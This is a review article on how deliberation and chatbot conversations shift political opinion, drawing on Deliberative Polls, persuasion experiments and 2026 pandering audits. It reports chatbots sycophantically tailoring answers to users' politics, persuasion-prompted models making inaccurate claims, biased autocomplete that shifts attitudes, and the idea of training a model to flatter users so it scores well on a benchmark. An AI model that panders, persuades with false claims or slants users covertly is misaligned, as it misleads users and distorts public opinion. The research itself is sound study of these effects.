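| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Reversion to the mean | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

Deliberation lowered τ on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of the 44 in 2023, so the mixing is very consistent, but it is small. In 2022, about 62 of every 100 pairs kept their order among people who deliberated, compared with about 65 in the control group, which had no discussions. Most of the reshuffling came from people answering the same question differently the second time, which is a good reason to distrust any study of opinion change without a control group.

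The effect of deliberation on the spread of opinion varied by issue. Opinions in the control groups nearly always converged a little, probably because people who have answered a question once think about it again. Deliberation sometimes added to this convergence and sometimes reversed it. In 2022, opinions on the typical question converged less among people who deliberated than among those who did not.

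Reversion to the mean is the tendency of high ratings to fall and low ratings to rise. Goyal and colleagues measure it as the correlation between starting opinion and change in opinion, with the sign flipped. Completely random answers would give a value of about 0.71, because someone who happens to answer 10 the first time will almost certainly answer lower the second time. Only the difference from the control group is therefore informative. The median difference was 0.019 in 2022 and 0.048 in 2023, so deliberation moderated people's views only slightly.

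Goyal and colleagues interpret mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of following the group. But movement toward group averages could also explain at least some of it. Suppose a person at 40 joins a group that averages 70, and a person at 50 joins a group that averages 30. If each moves halfway toward their group's average, they end up at 55 and 40. Their order has reversed without either of them weighing an argument. Because τ covers the whole sample, it counts swaps between people in different groups.

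Transcripts give better evidence about reasons. In a third poll, with 617 participants from 38 US colleges, language models rated 6,232 statements for support (0 = opposed, 1 = neutral, 2 = supportive), justification and novelty. When a group's average support was one unit higher, its members' opinions rose by 16 points more on a 100-point scale, and by 12 points more among members who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger in groups that backed up their statements with examples or anecdotes (an interaction coefficient of 0.470 on the original 10-point scale, p = 0.021). The novelty of the statements made no detectable difference (−0.118, p = 0.685).

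This poll had no control group, so a group's favorable talk about a proposal may have reflected a shift in opinion that was already under way, rather than caused it. The result for silent members makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since they may have been changing their minds for the same reasons as the speakers.

### Why some groups go to extremes

The legal scholar Sunstein (2000) is much more pessimistic about deliberation, arguing that like-minded people who talk to each other tend to grow more extreme. This effect, called group polarization, differs from the two kinds of polarization defined earlier. A group whose average moves from 70 to 80 has polarized in Sunstein's sense even if its members now agree more closely. If another group moves from 30 to 20 at the same time, issue polarization in the whole population increases.

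Sunstein gives two causes of group polarization. A group that leans one way hears more arguments for that side, and its members adjust their views to compare well with those around them. Deliberative Polls counteract the first with mixed groups and balanced briefings, and the second with confidential answers. They show that discussion need not make people more extreme, but they do not test discussion among people who already agree, which is what Sunstein's claim is about.

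The feared effects rarely appear under these conditions, according to records from 21 Deliberative Polls, most of them in the United States and Britain. The records cover 372 small groups and 2,601 group-issue pairs. The sizes below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feared effect | How often it happened | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions within the group became more alike | 60% of cases | Standard deviation fell by 1.3 points |
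| The group's average moved toward the nearer extreme | 45% of cases | Average moved 2.2 points toward the middle |
| The group's average moved toward the views of its male, richer or better-educated members | 45–48% of cases | Between 0.8 points toward them and 1.5 points away |

The typical individual answer moved by about 20 points, though some of that movement must come from unstable survey answers, and the average opinion on an issue moved by about 9. But the shape of the distribution didn't change in a consistent way.

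Other kinds of discussion have less reassuring results. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization, in which about half found that polarization increased and half found that it decreased. How a discussion is organized seems to matter at least as much as whether people talk.

### Five strangers and a ballot measure

Most conversations about politics have no moderator, briefing or panel of experts. In *Changing Opinions and Votes with Peer-to-Peer Communication*, Hüning, Mechtenberg and Wang (2021) tested a format closer to everyday talk. In the days before California's November 2018 election, they surveyed voters about Proposition 10, which would have let local governments expand rent control. They randomly invited about half of the 1,506 people in their final sample to chat online in groups of up to five strangers. The chats lasted 11 minutes on average.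 After the election, the researchers asked participants how they had voted, and 14% declined to say.

Taking part in a chat had no detectable effect on whether people switched sides, or in which direction. But each additional chat partner who shared a person's view lowered the odds of switching by about 32% (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 49%). Partners who disagreed had no detectable effect just by being there, but more arguments from the other side were associated with higher odds of switching. Hüning and colleagues identified these arguments with a machine-learning classifier.

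The effect of arguments was clear only among people who switched from supporting rent control to opposing it. Opponents argued more and were more confident that they understood the issue. Very few people switched the other way, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether arguments for rent control would have worked as well. Hüning and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups, but participants chose whether to argue, so the evidence about like-minded partners is stronger than the evidence about arguments.

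This supports part of Sunstein's account. People were less likely to change their minds when they were among like-minded others, but we can't tell from a measure of switching whether they also became more extreme. An assistant that mirrors its users could likewise make them less likely to change their minds without shifting their views.

### Chatbots compared with Deliberative Polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses past Deliberative Polls as a standard for judging chatbots. Its 65 proposals come from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine concern American policy, such as a wealth tax, nuclear power and voter identification. The other 36 come from the 2023 poll with Meta and concern how chatbots should behave.

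Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 Americans online and gave each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. In the political conversations, which lasted about 10 minutes, they told the models only not to reveal their name or maker. All participants rated the proposals before and after their conversation.

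On a scale from 0 to 100, individual answers moved by an average of 9 points on American policy and 13 points on chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues call these shifts modest compared with those produced by chatbots told to persuade. They mainly wanted to know whether the conversations moved opinion on the same proposals as the polls did. Across proposals, the change in average opinion after the conversations was positively associated with the change after deliberation, both for American policy (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no detectable association among people who had talked to a chatbot about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so the match probably didn't come from answering the survey twice or from simply using a chatbot.

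A p-value doesn't measure the strength of an association. If each proposal were an independent data point, those p-values would correspond to correlations of about 0.4, and the poll results would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the chatbot results. But proposals within a topic are related, so the true figure could be quite different. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that noise in both datasets makes the association look weaker than it is. The association also held within groups defined by party or starting opinion.

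Hewitt and colleagues found no significant differences between the six models after correcting for the number of tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed real differences. Hewitt and colleagues consider similarity between the models reassuring, because it would mean that no single company's model pulls its users in its own direction. However, if all six models made the same mistake, competition between them wouldn't offset it. Participants did notice differences in style, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures.

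The spread of opinion is where chatbots and polls seemed to part ways.

| Change, on a 0–100 scale | Deliberative Polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, American policy | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Standard deviation, chatbot policy | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −3.1 | +0.3 |

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain the rise in spread, because a chatbot may tell users what they want to hear more readily than a political opponent would. Under the straight-line rule, that would be a reply slope above 1. But spread can also rise if people react differently to the same replies. If the standard deviation started at 30 points, unpredictable individual shifts of about 8 points would raise it by 1.1 points, whatever the slope.

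The contrast in standard deviations is also less certain than it looks. The increase after chatbot conversations was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), and the decrease in the polls was not entirely due to deliberation. In the 2023 poll with Meta, Goyal and colleagues found that variance typically fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated, but also by 5.8% among people who only took the surveys. The difference in the party gap is more convincing, since America in One Room had already shown the gap narrowing relative to a control group, though Hewitt and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

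### What a matching average leaves open

Suppose that deliberation and chatbot conversations each raise average support for a proposal by 5 points. If half the population starts at 30 and half at 70, very different changes in opinion could produce that same rise.

| What happens | Lower camp | Upper camp | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up by 5 | 35 | 75 | 55 | 40 |
| Only opponents move | 40 | 70 | 55 | 30 |
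| Only supporters move | 30 | 80 | 55 | 50 |
| Everyone moves up by 5, and a fifth of each camp trades places | 35 | 75 | 55 | 40 |

If deliberation worked like the second row and a chatbot like the third, deliberation would bring the camps together and the chatbot would drive them apart, but a comparison of averages would show no difference. Measuring the spread as well, as Hewitt and colleagues did, would reveal the difference. It would not distinguish the first row from the last, which differ only in who holds which opinion. That requires a measure like τ. Hewitt and colleagues recorded each person's answers before and after, so they could calculate τ, but they don't report it. Their reported results therefore don't show whether chatbots change who holds which opinion as deliberation does.

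A correlation doesn't even guarantee that the averages move in the same direction. If deliberation changes support for three proposals by −10, 0 and +10 points, and a chatbot changes it by +1, +3 and +5, the correlation is a perfect 1, because the chatbot's effects rise in step with those of deliberation. Yet the chatbot raises support for a proposal that deliberation made less popular, and its effects are on average less than half the size. A chatbot that nudged users toward approving of everything could therefore do well on this measure. An association between averages isn't enough to support the claim by Hewitt and colleagues that their results suggest "broadly epistemically desirable effects".

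A chatbot and a Deliberative Poll may also shift opinion for different reasons. In a Deliberative Poll, participants hear from people who disagree with them and question experts who disagree with each other. A chatbot might produce the same shift with a good summary of the evidence, a misleading statistic or a one-sided case. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that models could be moving people in the right direction for the wrong reasons. They recommend using their benchmark alongside tests of whether a model makes users' beliefs more accurate and represents different viewpoints fairly.

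### Whether deliberated opinion is the right standard

The benchmark is based on the idea that an AI system should influence people roughly as a Deliberative Poll would have. Hewitt and colleagues defend it by arguing that people who disagree about policy can still agree on a fair way to discuss it. They add that poll participants learn about the issues and change their minds mainly because of reasons they accept.

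Neblo (2007) argues in *Change for the Better* that deliberation can change opinions without improving them. Whether it improves them depends on what caused the change, which could be social power or pressure to conform instead of good arguments. The 21 polls offer some reassurance, since groups did not regularly converge or move toward the views of their more advantaged members. So do the transcripts, in which justified statements were associated with larger shifts in opinion. But neither finding shows that participants ended up with better-founded opinions.

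Even if Deliberative Polls improve opinion, a chatbot that gets the same results may not share their virtues. Hewitt and colleagues describe their benchmark as procedural, meaning that it concerns how opinions change rather than which opinions people end up with, but it compares results. A company could train a model to flatter users into adopting the positions that participants in a past poll reached, and the model would score very well. Hewitt and colleagues respond that nobody should train models to do well on the benchmark. They don't regard a correlation of 1 as ideal, and they treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning to investigate. This use is much more defensible, because a mismatch can reveal a problem even if a match can't rule one out.

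People may also object that the polls favor one side, perhaps because of the briefing or the choice of experts. In America in One Room, opinion became more sympathetic to immigrants and refugees on all five of the divisive immigration proposals, and Republicans moved further than Democrats on every one. Hewitt and colleagues reply that talking with people who disagree isn't partisan, even when one side moves more. But they acknowledge that whoever chooses the material can't be completely neutral. They left immigration out of their benchmark because they judged that the relevant facts had changed too much since 2019.

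Deliberative Polls are a limited standard for chatbots because a poll records what one sample thought after one set of briefings, while chatbots answer with more recent information. If a new fact makes a policy look worse, a good chatbot should depart from the old result. Kroner Dale and colleagues also have to assume that a different random sample would have changed its views in much the same way. Organizers could check this by repeating the poll with new participants, which would also show how closely a chatbot should be expected to match a poll.

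## Chatbots told to argue one side: how far they move the average

Hewitt and colleagues let their chatbots discuss policy without telling them to take a side. Other researchers have told chatbots to argue for one candidate or policy and measured how far people's views moved. These experiments give the clearest estimates of uptake, because the researchers chose which side the chatbot took.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

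In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 US presidential election to rate their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. Some conversations were about policies and others about personality. The researchers told the chatbot which candidate the person preferred and instructed it to be polite and factual. Participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them.

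In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less, but accounts differ on the amount. Waldron gives 1.5 points in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), while Czarnek gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. People who already agreed with the chatbot became only slightly more favorable to their candidate, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). But their stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points.

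Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment just before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. Waldron reports that the chatbots there moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Across all participants, people who talked to chatbots arguing for opposite sides ended up 10 points apart. Each chatbot moved its users by about 5 points, which is the better guide to its effect on average opinion.

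The largest shifts came in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 voters without extreme views, those who heard the case for the proposal ended up 23 points more supportive than those who heard the case against. Voters probably had less firm opinions about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, which may explain the larger shifts.

### From points to uptake

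The gap between the two groups of users gives an estimate of uptake, w. Suppose one chatbot argues for 100 and the other for 0 with every user. A person who starts at x moves to x + w(100 − x) after talking to the first and to x − wx after talking to the second. The difference is 100w for any x, so dividing the gap by 100 gives w.

| Experiment | Gap between the two groups | Implied uptake |
|---|---|---|
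| US presidential election | 2.9 | 0.03 |
| Canadian election | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| Polish election | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, no extreme views | 22.7 | 0.23 |

The straight-line rule predicts that the gap doesn't depend on people's starting preference, and in Canada it didn't detectably do so. But a polite chatbot that concedes a few points may come across as less extreme than 0 or 100. If the replies came across as 20 and 80, uptake would be 0.05 in the United States and about 0.17 in the other two elections.

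The rule also predicts a weaker effect on people who already agree. If a chatbot argues for 100 and uptake is 0.05, someone at 10 moves 4.5 points and someone at 90 moves half a point. Supporters may be just as receptive as opponents but have less distance left to move.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position in conversations averaging nine minutes. Compared with a control group, people moved 9.4 points toward that position on average, and those who had initially disagreed moved 15.2. If the average person started near 50 and the model argued for 100, uptake was about 0.19 (9.4/50).

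The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what mattered.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9–3.6 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a simple instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
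| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The first and third changes are forms of post-training, the training or adjustment developers do after a model has learned from a large body of text. With the third, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So people can run a persuasive chatbot without access to the largest models.

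Information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots in the election experiments to avoid facts and evidence, their persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, which supports a causal role for facts.

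Fact-checking rated only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. The falsehoods look like a by-product of making as many claims as possible, but they could still leave many users with the same mistaken belief.

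Personalization has caused a lot of worry, but its effect is less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did find one for interactive messages. A campaign could apparently give everyone much the same arguments with little loss of persuasive effect, provided it did so in conversation.

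The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than its human competitors, who included elite debaters, four of them world champions. The experiments' estimates may therefore be too low for current models.

### Slant that users did not ask for

A chatbot can also influence people who only want information or help with writing. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely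 conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +5 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −3 |

GPT-4o's default summaries made readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did. Switching reference sources could therefore shift average opinion even if no one states a falsehood or tries to persuade. The finding doesn't establish which source was more neutral.

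The deliberately liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about 5 points each, so the gap between groups barely changed. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, which would widen the gap. The default summaries had an effect too small to detect within any one of the three groups.

Writing suggestions may have a larger effect. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026), 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers biased the suggestions toward one side, and users' attitudes moved toward it. According to Particle.news (*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*), the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or 12.5 points out of 100. This secondhand figure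 is surprisingly large for autocomplete.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments, perhaps because users partly wrote the biased views themselves. Warning users about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. The experiment shows how strongly biased suggestions could affect attitudes, but because the researchers introduced the bias, it isn't evidence that ordinary writing assistants are biased.

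### Who resists

Talking to a chatbot sometimes makes people hold their original view more strongly. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 Americans whether the government should spend more or less on defense. Each then talked to one of three chatbots, which gave the same facts but framed them neutrally, in favor of a cut or in favor of an increase. On average, people moved in the direction their chatbot favored. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that wanted a cut, and over half of liberals resisted the one that wanted an increase, and some of them hardened their original position.

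Wise and colleagues attribute this resistance to a clash of values, which is different from starting with an extreme opinion. Extreme opinions alone do not make people immune to a chatbot. In the Massachusetts experiment, strong opponents of legalizing psychedelics ended up about 15 points more favorable to it than a control group.

The defense study was small and covered a single issue. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out or did not finish the required exchanges, and those who stayed may have reacted differently from those who left. Some people also give a more extreme answer the second time they see a question, whatever happens in between. Even so, a minority who move away from a chatbot's position can offset much of the movement toward it. If a third of users move 3 points away and the rest move 3 points toward it, the average moves by only 1 point.

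Resistance could become more common as AI becomes a partisan issue. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they see a model as politically biased. Most people in its control group had no strong opinion about such bias yet, but President Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke". If conservatives come to distrust chatbots more than liberals do, uptake will differ between the two groups, and the same chatbot could affect them very differently.

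### From individual shifts to the population average

The change in a population's average is the share of people who use the chatbot multiplied by the average shift among them. If 13% of voters consult a chatbot about politics and each moves 3 points in the same direction, the average moves by 0.13 × 3 = 0.39 points. The 13% comes from the UK survey around the 2024 election, which asked about information relevant to people's vote. When the survey asked which sources people had used for political information, only 9% named chatbots, which would reduce the shift to 0.27 points.

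Reach matters as much as persuasiveness. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of traditional election ads, which implies that an ad moves its viewers by roughly 1 point. An ad that reached half the electorate would move the average by 0.5 points, more than the chatbot would if it reached 13%.

When chatbots argue opposite sides, their effects on the average offset each other. If a fraction q of users hear one side, the rest hear the other, and both sides are equally persuasive, the average moves by 0.39 × (2q − 1) points. With a 60–40 split that is about 0.08 points, and with an even split it is zero. Lin and colleagues assigned sides at random so that the effects would cancel and their experiment would not shift opinion overall.

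Even if chatbots for both sides reach equally many people, the average can shift when one side persuades better. Suppose the US had equal numbers of likely Trump and Harris voters, and all of them talked to a chatbot arguing for the other candidate. Trump voters would move 3.9 points toward Harris and Harris voters 1.5 to 2.3 points toward Trump, shifting the average 0.8 to 1.2 points toward Harris. The two camps would also move closer together. If people instead chose chatbots that shared their views, the average might barely change while the camps moved further apart.

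### Repetition and fading

Whether small shifts add up depends on how long they last. Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again more than a month later and estimated that 34% of the initial change in candidate preference remained. If everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original opinion, the figure would be 25%. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month.

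The American estimate, which comes from comparing each person's immediate change with their later change, is less certain than it sounds. A direct comparison of the people who had talked to the two opposing chatbots gave a similar figure, 26% of the original effect, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The follow-up had fewer participants and a smaller effect to detect, so this result is weak evidence that the effect persisted and does not show that it disappeared.

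Suppose each conversation moves a user 3 points and a third of that remains a month later. The effect might keep shrinking to a third every month, or the remaining third might be permanent. A single follow-up isn't enough to tell which is true, but the two lead to very different totals over a year.

| Pattern of use over a year | Users' shift after the last conversation | Population average, with 13% using it |
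|---|---|---|
| One conversation in total | 3 | 0.4 |
| One a month, effect keeps fading | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| One a week, effect keeps fading | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| One a month, a third is permanent | 14 | 1.8 |

These totals assume that the twelfth conversation is as persuasive as the first. It probably isn't, because by then users' views have less room to shift and they have already heard many of the arguments.

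### When people ask their own questions

In everyday use, people usually turn to a chatbot to find something out, and the alternative is often a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK trials in which chatbots and search engines raised political knowledge about equally. Participants used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral or a search engine to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19.

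Participants' opinions changed along with their knowledge. Research made them agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by nearly the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This similarity suggests that the shift came from the information people found rather than from bias specific to the chatbots, though a slant shared by both sources would produce the same result.

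In a second trial with 1,711 people, GPT-4o produced the same gains in knowledge when it was told to be persuasive or sycophantic. This may not contradict the persuasion experiments, because the trial mainly measured whether people could tell true claims from false ones. A person can learn accurate facts from a chatbot and still move toward the side it favors. The persuasive chatbot also argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have canceled out in the average.

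Political chatbots probably have smaller effects outside experiments. Researchers paid participants to talk to a chatbot, whereas most voters would have to choose to. A reviewer in the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025) points out that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and that real voters face distractions. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that voters encounter many competing messages during a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to keep up a long, fact-filled political discussion, although their participants averaged seven turns when only two were required.

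These objections apply less to slant that users didn't ask for, because they encounter it while using assistants for other reasons. About half of US adults use chatbots. If all of them read one summary that moved them 2.5 points, as GPT-4o's history summaries did relative to Wikipedia's, average opinion on the related issue would shift by about 1.2 points, three times as much as in the example with 13% of voters.

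## Audits of how chatbot answers change with the user's politics

When nobody tells a chatbot which side to take, researchers have to estimate its neutral point and reply slope from audits, in which they ask it the same political questions while posing as different users. The 2026 audits seem to contradict each other. One found that chatbots draw people away from the extremes, while others found that chatbots adapt their answers to users' existing views. In the examples below, 0 is the far left and 100 is the far right.

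### The Financial Times analysis

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, tested the most widely used chatbots in March 2026 on questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views. Two secondhand accounts, by the news site Hvylya and by a critic writing for UnHerd (2026), describe the method:

1. Each chatbot discussed 61 topics from the survey, several times each, with simulated users (language models playing the part of people).
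2. Half of the simulated users had no political background. The other half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans.
3. YouGov data on the partisan preferences of each chatbot's users determined which simulated users went to which chatbot.
4. A user's new opinion was a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on their initial position and 20% on the chatbot's reply.

The last step is the straight-line rule with an uptake of 0.2.

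Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, reports that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all pushed users toward the center-left by similar amounts, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, pushed them toward the center-right. For most people that meant a slight move to the left or right, but the first three moved users on the far left toward the center, and Grok did the same for hardline conservatives. On average, hardliners on both sides moved toward the center even when the chatbot had information about their politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are overrepresented on social media.

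The UnHerd critic, James Rosen-Birch, objects that the 20% weight is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch took it from persuasion experiments, apparently those by Hackenburg and colleagues, and uptake in an ordinary conversation could well be lower. However, the weight affects only how far users move. Even with 2% uptake, a user moves toward the center whenever the reply is less extreme than their own view.

Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which seems unfair, since half of the simulated users had a persona so that the chatbots could adapt to it. A better objection is that a reply can moderate hardliners just by being less extreme than they are. Someone at 95 moves toward the center after reading a reply at 85, which most people would still consider extreme. This movement therefore rules out an assistant that fully mirrors or exaggerates hardliners' views, but it doesn't show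 that the replies were moderate.

### Audits that found tailoring

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, an older model) and Grok in longer conversations. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play five characters, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, in three tones. The characters never stated their ideology. They argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccines, tried to win the chatbot over, and ended the conversation with a code word that showed whether they thought they had succeeded or never would.

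*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. These rates don't show that the slope is close to 1, because a chatbot can agree with users of different politics without changing its position. For example, it could agree with the populist character that people have a right to question official medical claims, and with the mainstream liberal that medical professionals should determine whether vaccines are safe.

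The factual questions that followed each conversation are more informative, because their wording was the same for every character. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" to the populist about 60–70% of the time and to the centrist and liberal characters more than 85% of the time. Grok's rate fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for the populist. Much of the difference was hedging, such as acknowledging "concerns" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. ChatGPT almost always told every character "no" when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good. It also gave them all much the same account of the main cause of global warming, so its reply slope on those two questions was close to 0.

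Recommendations varied too. Grok gave 85% of its suggestions for books by conservative authors to the two conservative characters. ChatGPT spread its suggestions of liberal authors more evenly, with 29% going to the most left-wing of the five characters and 14% to the most right-wing. When ChatGPT recommended restaurants, 39% of its health-food suggestions went to the most left-wing character, compared with 20% under an equal split.

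Bisbee and colleagues consider their results an upper bound, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. To look for a similar pattern in real conversations, they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT. They counted politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and separately scored the user's and ChatGPT's messages in each of 7,674 conversations from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). They excluded conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective.

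When a user's score was one unit higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 units higher. This is a reply slope for wording rather than position. The fitted line's neutral point is 49.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. When Bisbee and colleagues compared different conversations by the same user, the slope was 0.42.

The slope for positions could be lower than the slope for wording, because a chatbot can use a conservative term to reject a conservative claim, as when it tells a user there is no evidence of widespread "voter fraud." But many WildChat conversations were too short to reveal much about the user, which would make the slope lower than in a long political discussion.

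A Brazilian study covered many more models but told them the user's politics outright. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas questioned 21 models, first with no information about the user, then with a left-wing user, and then with a right-wing one. Without that information, 20 of the models were left of the midpoint, some only just, and Grok 4.1 was to the right. All 21 moved toward the user's side when they were told the user's politics.

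Models differed a lot in how much their answers changed. On the researchers' "chameleon index", a small Llama model changed least, and Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano changed most. Model size alone did not explain the difference. Answers varied more with the user's politics on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions, possibly because developers train models to be careful about the last three topics. So an assistant's reply slope varies by topic, and seems to be low where there is a firm factual consensus or a safety rule and higher on ordinary political disagreements.

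### How both findings can hold

The tailoring audits compare replies to different users, which shows whether the slope is above 0. Burn-Murdoch compared each reply with the view of the user who received it, which shows whether the slope is below 1. A slope between 0 and 1 would produce both results.

Suppose an assistant has a neutral point of 40 and a slope of 0.5, and its users have an uptake of 0.2.

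| User's opinion | Assistant's reply | Opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 13 |
| 30 | 35 | 31 |
| 50 | 45 | 49 |
| 70 | 55 | 67 |
| 90 | 65 | 85 |

Every user moves toward 40. The far left moves right, everyone from 50 up moves left, and the gap between the two outermost users shrinks from 80 points to 72. Burn-Murdoch reports this pattern for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. A neutral point of about 60 would produce the pattern he reports for Grok. An auditor who read only the middle column would conclude that the assistant panders, because it makes a left-wing case to one user and a right-wing case to another.

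But assistants with slopes between 0 and 1 can have very different effects. Hardliners would move inward with a slope of either 0 or 0.9, but the gap between the outermost users would shrink to 64 with the first and only to 78.4 with the second. To find out whether assistants bring people together enough to matter, an audit has to place the user's view and the reply on the same scale and report the slope for each issue. The WildChat analysis comes closest, but it measures only words.

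Slopes may also change during a conversation. Bisbee and colleagues found that the chatbot's text became slightly more similar to the user's as they talked, by 0.0016 per turn on a measure where most averages were between 0.65 and 0.80. Most of the convergence came in conversations with the populist character, whose text initially differed most from the chatbot's. The chatbots sometimes encouraged the characters, especially the more extreme ones, to take political action. Reading a case for action might make some users more extreme, even if the average reply is more moderate than they are.

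### Where the neutral point lies

Audits that leave out the user's politics may not measure the neutral point, because a model can still guess who is asking. Suppose an assistant has a neutral point of 50 and a slope of 0.5, and treats anyone who asks about politics as though they were at 30. Its reply will be at 40, and an auditor will report a left-wing bias when the assistant is actually tailoring its reply to the user it assumes.

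Results also depend on the task. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write more than 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, such as whether to nationalize schools. The tasks included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the texts favored no single party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced. Grok was the exception and differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

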